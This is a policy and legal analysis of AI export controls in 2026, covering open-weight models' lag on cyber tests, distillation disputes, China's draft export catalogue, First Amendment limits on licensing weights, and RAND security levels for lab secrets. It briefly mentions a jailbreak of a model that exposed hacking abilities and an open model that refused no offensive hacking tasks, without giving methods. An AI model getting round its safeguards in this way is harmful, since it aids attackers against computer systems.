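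Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. But OpenAI agreed to this before release, while Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and, according to the government, refused to withdraw it. The government may have treated the two companies differently because of that refusal, its earlier quarrel with Anthropic, or the models themselves. An export order against a company on good terms with the administration would be better evidence of what prompts such orders than anything in this case.

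## Whether controls hold when others release comparable models

Anthropic's main complaint about the June order was that other companies' models could already do what had alarmed officials. If so, the order kept nothing from attackers. A control achieves more when the controlled model has a lead, because attackers then have to wait for a comparable model that they can use. That will probably be an open-weight model, since nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded one. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore roughly the longest delay a government can gain by controlling closed models. For a longer delay, it would also have to slow the developers who are catching up.

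### How far behind open models are

Analysts usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by scoring an open model on a set of tests, finding the earliest closed model with about the same score, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on general scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's own general index, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

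Hacking skills seem to take longer to reach open models. Epoch AI's running collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October comparison on a cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its own tests in more detail in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months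 older. In similar tests, open models from 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

How far behind a single model appears to be depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on the chart. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, and on the simulated network it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which had not been among the best at hacking. A general index averages many skills, so a developer can catch up on most of them and still be well behind on long attacks. AISI can't tell whether the open models got stuck because they knew too little about hacking or because they lost track of a long plan.

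Public tests may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Developers can train for a test they have seen, and public questions can end up in training data by accident. For a decision about cyber controls, the six-to-seven-month figure is more useful than the two to four months on the general indexes, because it measures the ability officials are worried about.

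These numbers are not forecasts, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly closer than they looked. In June, Uren (2026) had already concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could restrict such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. That is probably right over a few years, but AISI's figures suggest that a delay of some months was still possible when he wrote.

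### What a few months are worth

A delay is worth what defenders get done in it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the costs and benefits compare.

A group of hospitals runs 1,000 machines. A developer gives a new closed model to the group's software suppliers, who use it to find a serious flaw in every machine. The group patches 600 office computers within three months. Another 300 run clinical systems that staff can take offline only on planned dates, so patching those takes six months. The last 100 are old devices that no supplier will patch, and the group replaces ten a month starting in the fourth month.

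Once attackers get a comparable model, each machine still exposed has a 5% chance of a break-in that costs $200,000, an expected loss of $10,000 per machine. Until then, the restriction costs the group $200,000 a month in work it could have done with the model. The table leaves out any repairs made after the attackers catch up.

| Attackers catch up after | Machines still exposed | Expected loss from attacks | Cost of the restriction | Total |
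|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,000 | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million |
| 3 months | 400 | $4.0 million | $0.6 million | $4.6 million |
| 6 months | 70 | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | $1.9 million |
| 12 months | 10 | $0.1 million | $2.4 million | $2.5 million |

Six months is the best of these four delays only because of the numbers chosen. In general, another month of delay is worth its cost if the group repairs more than 20 machines in that month, since 20 machines at $10,000 each equal the $200,000 the month costs. After the sixth month, the group repairs only ten a month. If each break-in did twice as much damage, repairing ten would be enough to break even.

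If most of the machines were old devices, a longer delay would be poor value, even though far more of them would still be exposed. The group would do better to spend the money on replacing the devices faster. Long delays help defenders who are making slow but steady progress, but do little for those who can't afford to start.

The example also assumes that the suppliers have the model. If the restriction also kept it from them, they would find none of the flaws, and the delay would burden the group without making it any safer. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start. The June order stopped some of them from working until officials restored their access.

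Fixing a flaw can reveal it to attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the change while users are still vulnerable. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have had to click only once. Holding back a stronger model gives no protection against this, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. Defenders who use the extra months to find hundreds of flaws must therefore also deliver the updates quickly.

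### Where export law can still reach open weights

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Khawam was a State Department lawyer for more than a decade, according to his profile at Just Security, and now works at the Law Reform Institute.

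Export licensing depends on an exporter who knows what it is sending and can refuse to send it. Once a model's weights are published, people can get them from each other without the developer. American export rules also generally exclude published information. If a Chinese company trains and publishes a model in China, there may never have been a transfer for American officials to license.

The US government can best act earlier, when the developer needs chips. For example, the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent the computing power for their next models. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, notes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods, which is another reason to concentrate on chips. But chip controls also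 slow down a company's harmless work.

BIS can send an American company a letter requiring it to get a licence before sending unpublished model weights to a foreign customer. Officials could try to use such a letter to stop the company from publishing the weights at all, but they would have to defend the letter against a free-speech challenge.

Export law can still apply after a model is published, because the ban on helping foreign weapons programmes also covers the use of open models. If a company adapts an open model for one customer and keeps the result private, the exclusion for published material probably doesn't cover the adapted model. These rules are effective against businesses that have lawyers and something to lose, but they would rarely stop a criminal gang that adapts a model itself.

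The hardware needed to run a large open model offers limited protection, because attackers can rent servers. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at AISI's simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the older closed models in the comparison. Attackers will also need servers less over time, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. In the meantime, officials could require hosting companies to check their customers, which might catch careless attackers.

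### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can use distillation to improve their own models with only ordinary hosted access to a developer's model, even if the developer guards its weights perfectly. The 2025 control list entry for model weights would not have stopped this.

The main dispute in 2026 was over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build it, and threatened investigations and sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with a short commentary, describes the ministry's reply as the Chinese government's first direct response. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. In its own English version, the ministry accused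 the United States of stigmatising Chinese companies and sanctioning them on "fabricated grounds".

The ministry's second argument is true but does little to answer the accusation against Moonshot. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects. Moonshot is accused of distilling other companies' models without permission.

The most convincing evidence of distillation would be an American company's records of linked accounts sending huge numbers of systematic questions. Outsiders can't see those records, and the companies that hold them compete with Moonshot. Similar answers from two models are much weaker evidence, because the internet is now full of AI-written text and any new model may have learned from it. The lag of a few months between closed and open models is also inconclusive, because widespread distillation would produce it but a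 shortage of chips could too.

A competitor can't train its own model on another model's answers until it can query that model, so limiting early access to a few dozen known partners delays distillation as well as attacks. A public launch ends both delays, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can then limit heavy use and look for accounts that behave alike, but a patient competitor can spread its questions over many accounts. Sanctions might deter the next company, but they can't recall weights that have already been published.

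### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on its own AI. Announcement No. 48, from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry, is a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI that concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in medicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

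China's draft revision of its export-control catalogue would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for another 26, a ministry spokesperson told the news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The ban covers AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, while technology for finding software flaws with AI would need a licence. That is a sensible place to draw the line, since attackers and defenders do the same work until they have found a flaw. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the ban would also cover large models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

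*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, reports that general models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, so this limit is easier to check than the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. But parameter count is an even rougher guide to danger than training operations, because a smaller model with better training can be more capable, and a company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid needing a licence.

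The draft places few limits on open release. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not cover Kimi K3, despite the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. A successor of the same size would need a licence before publication, but the company would get it automatically, almost as soon as it filed. Companies would not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, in an app or in a small version on their own devices. They would need one to install the model on servers abroad, but it would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own foreign cloud.

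This is close to the American list entry of 2025 and very different from the June order. Like the 2025 entry, it has the odd result that a Chinese company could face a real review before installing a large model for one customer in Brazil, but only a formality before releasing it to the whole world. A general model that is good at writing malicious code would be a harder case, because an automatic licence makes little sense for a technology that nobody may export. How officials classify such models will matter more than the 2 trillion limit.

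One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they must keep doing so until the revised catalogue comes into force. The requirement applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and officials can add other cases. It also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must state the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. The rule on foreign takeovers fits with other recent policy. In April, Caixin reported that China's planning agency wanted Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus.

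The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. It consulted major companies beforehand and promises to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. Two months earlier, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft mostly postpones that decision. Open releases can continue, but officials would receive a filing for each large new release and could later make licence approval discretionary instead of automatic.

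### Chinese substitutes and the chance of an agreement

Opponents of American controls warn that such controls push foreign customers towards Chinese models, and events within days of the June order seemed to prove them right. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, advertising it as a model without borders that any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

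The timing is weak evidence that the order drove anyone away. Neither Z.ai nor Rio could have built a model in two days, so both must have started before the letter arrived. Customers also have other reasons to choose Chinese models, including the lower prices in AISI's tests and the freedom to adapt them. But the order did give Z.ai a strong selling point, because customers who had just seen an American model become unavailable overnight could see the appeal of weights that nobody can take back.

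Cody (2026) goes further in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, arguing that the government's reversal showed how hard the order was to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. But officials lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to a list of commitments, so they may have lifted it because they got what they wanted.

If customers do move, safety may suffer as well as American sales. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Someone who switches to it from Fable 5 gets a somewhat weaker model with almost no safeguards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority, because most of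 the capable ones are now Chinese. American open models would give customers an alternative, but users can remove the safeguards from those models too.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks that Chinese companies give away weights to sell the products around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks. Customers who use these weights depend less on their supplier than those who use a hosted American model, because they keep a working copy whatever happens. Their dependence could still grow if they come to need Chinese cloud services and updates.

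Controls in both countries might, however, make an agreement possible. A government can't promise to keep dangerous models from spreading unless it has some legal power over the companies that make them, and China's draft would give its government more of that power. The ministry's spokesperson called for talks with other countries on the proliferation of AI and the risk of losing control of it. Caixin reported in late September that the United States and China had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI.

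Two governments could make a limited agreement not to let their companies publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability. Violations would be much easier to detect than under most arms control agreements, because publication is public and no inspectors would be needed. But a violation could not be undone. The governments would also have to agree in advance on who tests the models, and each would still be free to use stronger ones in secret.

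So far there is little sign that China wants its controls to lead to such an agreement. The same draft covers solar panels and gene therapy, which suggests that protecting Chinese industry is at least part of the purpose. The draft also makes open release easy, whereas an agreement would have to make it hard for the most dangerous models. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. This promise looks more like competition for customers than restraint.

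The claim about substitution has better support, at least for ordinary customers, who care about price and reliable supply. It counts more against sudden, open-ended orders like the one in June than against a short delay with a published end date, which gives customers less reason to rebuild their software around another model. Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time, but doubts they can still decide which country leads in AI once open models are being adapted worldwide. The hospital example suggests that even the more modest aim of gaining time is worthwhile only while defenders have the model and are using it.

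## Whether US courts would allow controls on models and AI research

If open models catch up within months, a judge who suspends a control for that long would in effect end it. The main legal risk is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a chatbot's answers are speech, so lawyers must argue from cases about encryption, newspapers and terrorism. Those cases suggest that the government could defend a carefully written licensing law for the release of weights, but would usually lose if it tried to stop private researchers from publishing their papers. Courts could uphold or strike down limits on hosted access, depending on how much harmless use the limits stop.

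### The tests a judge could apply

A judge would first ask whether the rule restricts speech. If it doesn't, almost any sensible reason would justify it. If it does, the judge would ask whether the rule depends on what is said. Mark and Scher contrast a ban on cannabis images in public-service announcements, which targets a particular subject, with a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m., which applies regardless of subject.

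A rule that singles out a subject or an opinion faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test in practice, according to Lawfare. A neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not burden speech more than that interest requires.

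Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, because the public never sees what the government has banned. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher, like many other lawyers, treat that phrase as the standard, although it does not appear in the Court's short ruling.

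### What the encryption cases decided

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the academic paper that explained it. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was still protected even though a computer could run it.

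The appeals opinion in *Bernstein*, which campaigners often cite as proof that code is speech, has no legal force because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The State Department then settled and let Bernstein post his work, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Other courts have still borrowed the opinion's reasoning, but have reached results more favorable to the government.

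In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit treated the code as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally.

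*Corley* is the better guide to AI because officials worry about what a model does. Later courts mostly ruled the same way. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 decision that upheld an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the argument that code is speech. In 2015 a Texas court refused to suspend export rules that kept plans for 3D-printed guns off the internet.

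Rozenshtein also repeats an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made to *Junger*. If something counted as speech because people can learn about it by seeing or using it, the First Amendment would cover everything. Handing someone a padlock would be speech because it shows them how the padlock works, and robbing a bank would be speech because people can learn from it how banks are robbed.

### Licensing the release of weights

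Programmers write source code partly for each other to read, whereas weights are billions or trillions of numbers produced by a training run. Rozenshtein compares a few lines of code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't say what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine and that there is no general right to distribute them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise call the release of weights conduct, not speech.

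Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. That overstates the ruling. Rozenshtein points out that the judges expressly left open whether object code is protected.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He regards a language model as a representation of an enormous collection of human speech. Its developers decide what goes into the collection and how much each part counts, much as editors do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't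 read weights, since they can't read the etched surface of a CD either.

The CD comparison is weak because a CD player returns the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a model writes text that nobody put into it. Paradis accepts that there is a difference but knows of no legal rule that makes it matter. His argument about editing is better, but it mostly protects a developer's choice of viewpoint, and a licence that depends on whether a model can break into computers has nothing to do with viewpoint. A judge could therefore accept that weights are speech and still follow *Corley*.

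Rozenshtein allows two exceptions to his view. Someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, in which case the restriction would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. A ban on publishing weights might also stop people from using models to speak, though he considers this unlikely because most people use closed models and don't need the weights. That reasoning would be less convincing if the government restricted both open weights and hosted access.

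In 2024, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield applied the same reasoning to California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions against their use. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published by Lawfare, they conclude that the bill would face intermediate scrutiny at most and would survive it. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters can't burn effigies until it ends. But they think the law would fail if officials rejected every certificate without reading it or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

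Mark and Scher are less confident about which test a court would apply. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, an examiner has to read what it writes, so a court might decide that the law targets speech on a particular subject and apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States, which helps its case on AI because much of the danger lies in the future. But the comparison is imperfect, because *Holder* concerned people who worked directly with named groups, while a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

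How officials run the licensing system matters as much as which test applies. A law that makes people ask permission to speak is what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Courts can accept one if it meets four conditions:

- The law gives clear standards for approval and refusal.
- Officials decide promptly.
- An applicant can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

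A purely neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech may not need all of these protections, but no developer or official can know beforehand how a court will classify a rule about weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections because it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems right, because a deadline and a right of appeal would burden the government far less than losing the whole system in court.

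With those protections and a clear law behind it, the government would probably win. Its case would be much weaker if it tried to stop publication with a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which gave no reasons and set no standard. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic about federal regulation in general and thinks recent rulings have left little room for it.

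### Restricting hosted access

Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but never its weights, so a free-speech case would be about the answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects the answers because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design safeguards. Salib disagrees in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024). Because a chatbot can produce almost any statement, including many that its makers never thought of, he considers its answers no more the makers' speech than a child's words are her parents'. He still accepts weaker protection for the answers, because people use chatbots as tools for speaking.

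Users have rights even if Salib is correct about developers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a person who uses a model to express something, even when the model words it in a way the person did not foresee. Readers have rights too, and the Supreme Court relied on them in 1965 when it struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it.

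The strength of a First Amendment challenge therefore depends largely on who loses access. Foreigners abroad have little claim to First Amendment protection, so an order that affects only them is fairly safe. Foreigners living in the United States have a much stronger claim, which makes any order that relies on the deemed-export rule harder to defend. Americans, who also lost access to Fable 5, have the strongest claim.

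If someone had challenged the June order on free speech grounds, the government could have answered that it never restricted Americans, that users could still write and learn with dozens of other models, and that it was controlling a hacking tool. Those are good arguments for intermediate scrutiny, but the order might have failed even that test. It stopped every kind of use because of one jailbreak, which Anthropic later blocked with a filter, and officials kept Fable 5 unavailable long after they knew that Americans had lost access to it. A narrower order, such as one limiting Mythos 5's hacking abilities to vetted security teams, would probably survive.

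Anthropic could also have objected to the procedure. The Constitution normally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes something valuable from them. Mark and Scher discuss a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court said Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Courts have made an exception for emergencies, such as the seizure of diseased food. A jailbreak that exposed a dangerous new ability might qualify, but the government would find it harder to prove an emergency if eight other models could match the jailbreak's results.

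A company that officials single out could also argue that it was treated unequally. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding the use of a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. Mark and Scher think an AI developer is very unlikely to win this way, since the government needs only a rational reason for the difference. Mythos 5's unusual skill at hacking would probably be enough. A claim that the government retaliated against a company for its speech is more serious, and doesn't depend on whether models are speech. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated.

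### Classifying papers and methods

A research paper is plainly speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research fully, and company research perhaps somewhat less. A law that let officials classify private research would be a classic prior restraint, because it would forbid people from publishing their own work. The government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard to justify it.

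Labelling AI research secret would not be enough to stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the New York Times obtained them, and the government still had to ask a court to stop publication. The one judge who enforced the "born secret" rule, in the *Progressive* case, did so only temporarily, and the article was about a hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power nobody doubted. Writing in 2025, Mark and Scher knew of no demonstration that AI could be as destructive.

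Officials have had more cause for alarm since then, but the evidence concerns finished models rather than research. A paper on cheaper training does harm only if a reader obtains the chips, trains a dangerous model and then misuses it or loses control of it. That damage might be irreparable, but it would not be direct or immediate. A paper containing a working attack on the encryption that banks use would come much closer to the standard. But a researcher's lawyer would cite officials' statement in December 2026 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the newly discovered weaknesses.

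Training code is a harder case than a paper. Mark and Scher think it probably has First Amendment protection, because engineers write it in readable languages and discuss it with each other, as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Paradis considers algorithms less protected than models, the reverse of Mark and Scher's ranking. He treats algorithms as instructions and notes that courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions for tax evasion, drug-making and murder for hire. But punishing someone for helping with a crime is easier to justify than making every researcher ask permission first.

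The government could prosecute people after they publish, though by then rivals would have the method. A trial may also force prosecutors to reveal more secrets, and Mark and Scher say officials often handle leaks quietly for that reason. Secrecy is much easier to enforce against people who have agreed to it, such as contractors with security clearances. A researcher who hasn't agreed to it would probably win unless the paper came close to giving instructions for an attack.

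### Why Congress would have to act

Even when a rule restricts no speech, officials can issue it only if Congress has given them the power to do so. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have led judges to enforce this limit more strictly.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants allowed it to push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that such a large change needed a much clearer statement from Congress.

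*Loper Bright* (2024) applies to smaller questions too. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Now they must decide for themselves what the law means. They may still consider how thorough and consistent the agency has been, but that would not help the Commerce Department much on hosted access. Its export bureau advised companies for years that remote use of software was a service, and then treated access to Fable 5 as an export.

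Mark and Scher are certain that licensing AI models is a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Biden's 2023 order asked to write AI standards, has no power to enforce them. A new law would have to make clear that the agency may restrict the release of weights, access to models or the publication of research, though it would not have to list every measure. It should also specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model, so that everyone knows when a hearing is due.

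Congress would also need to deal with procedural delays. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must get approval before asking ten or more companies the same questions. According to Mark and Scher, preparation can take about seven months, and the White House budget office can then take up to 60 days to review the request. New safety tests could require new questions and another round of approval.

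*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the publisher's page for their analysis, describes it as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise. A new law would solve the problem of authority, but Congress can't exempt a research ban from the First Amendment.

### What export control's exemption changes

Export control looks like a way around these obstacles because Congress has exempted it from most ordinary procedure. Under the U.S. Code, officials carrying out the 2018 export statute are, with two exceptions, not subject to the main federal rules on public comment, agency hearings and judicial review. The exemption predates that statute. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under an earlier export law as "final and unreviewable". The arms-export statute has a similar exemption from the rules on rulemaking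 and hearings, according to *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, a regulation of ATF, the federal firearms agency.

In most fields, a company can ask a court to cancel a decision that an agency hasn't explained properly, and the unexplained June letter would have been at serious risk of being cancelled on those grounds. Export law doesn't allow that argument. A company can still claim that officials went beyond the statute altogether, as Legion LegalTech did, but judges usually accept such claims only when an agency has clearly overstepped. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was "plausible", which may be enough to defeat such a claim.

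The exemption could also weaken *Loper Bright* in export cases. The Supreme Court based that decision on the general statute about judicial review, and the export law exempts actions taken under it from the relevant part of that statute. No court has settled whether judges must defer to the Commerce Department's reading of "export". Challengers could still invoke the major questions doctrine, which doesn't depend on the same statute, but Congress clearly authorised controls on the export of emerging technologies. They would have a better case if officials used that power to stop an American company from publishing model weights at home.

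Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and they heard Bernstein's and Junger's although they could not ordinarily review licensing decisions. In a speech case, the exemption from review weakens the government's position, because a right to go to court is one of the four conditions for a valid licensing system. Export control is therefore hardest to defend when it is used against publication, which is also where it is quickest to use. Congress could keep some of the speed by letting officials block a release at once if they had to justify the decision to a judge within days.

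## What keeping AI development secret would require

Courts accept secrecy most readily when people have agreed to it, as employees with security clearances do. If Congress let officials classify AI methods, the government would therefore depend heavily on the laboratories that invent them to keep them secret. Those laboratories would have to change whom they employ, where people work and what colleagues tell each other. Whether these changes are worthwhile depends partly on how large an advantage a secret method gives and how long that advantage lasts.

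### What a secret method is worth

A better training method has the same effect as extra chips. In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite eight months as the time it takes for the computing power needed for a given performance to halve. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are eight months ahead can do with 10,000 chips what its rival needs 20,000 to do. More generally, a lead of *t* months is equivalent to multiplying the laboratory's number of chips by 2^(t/8).

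Progress may now be faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lead of t months is worth a factor of 6^(t/12), or about 2.4 for a six-month lead.

| Lead in methods | Multiplier if required computing power halves every eight months | Multiplier at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
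| 8 months | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 6.0 |

Suppose the leader spends $500 million on computing for one model. At the faster rate, a rival six months behind would have to spend about $1.2 billion to match it. Stealing the whole lead would save the rival about $700 million on that model, and more on later ones.

These figures cover everything one laboratory knows and the other doesn't. A single method usually contributes much less. If an eight-month lead at the slower rate came from ten equally useful methods, each would improve efficiency by only about 7%. A few breakthroughs contribute far more, but officials would have to recognise them early to classify them in time.

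Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect secret methods to lose their value as rivals discover them independently or find something better, some within weeks and others only after years. A thief who lacks the chips to use a method could still sell it to someone who has them.

### What each level of protection adds

To work out what protecting such methods would require, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others took part remotely. The experts rated which attacks various adversaries could carry out and how well different protections would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find protections that were too weak or unnecessarily strong, then adjusted their five security levels accordingly.

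The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. Most of the participants were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research. The study is therefore better evidence about espionage than about how much secrecy would harm research.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
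| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security, such as two-step login, encryption and monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, company-managed devices, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten experts with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
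| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption for each compartment, networks with no outside connection, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Isolated buildings, government-cleared staff, no remote work, nobody in two of the most secret compartments |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 slows people down noticeably, but defence contractors already work that way. At level 4, employees must report certain personal relationships, let the company review what they publish, and take holidays, partly so that a stand-in can notice anything odd. At level 5, they may have to live on site. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

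Compartments are the main protection. They divide secret work into separate areas, so an employee or intruder who gets into one doesn't learn what is in the others. The RAND study illustrates this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, somebody cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. By level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff deliver it by hand.

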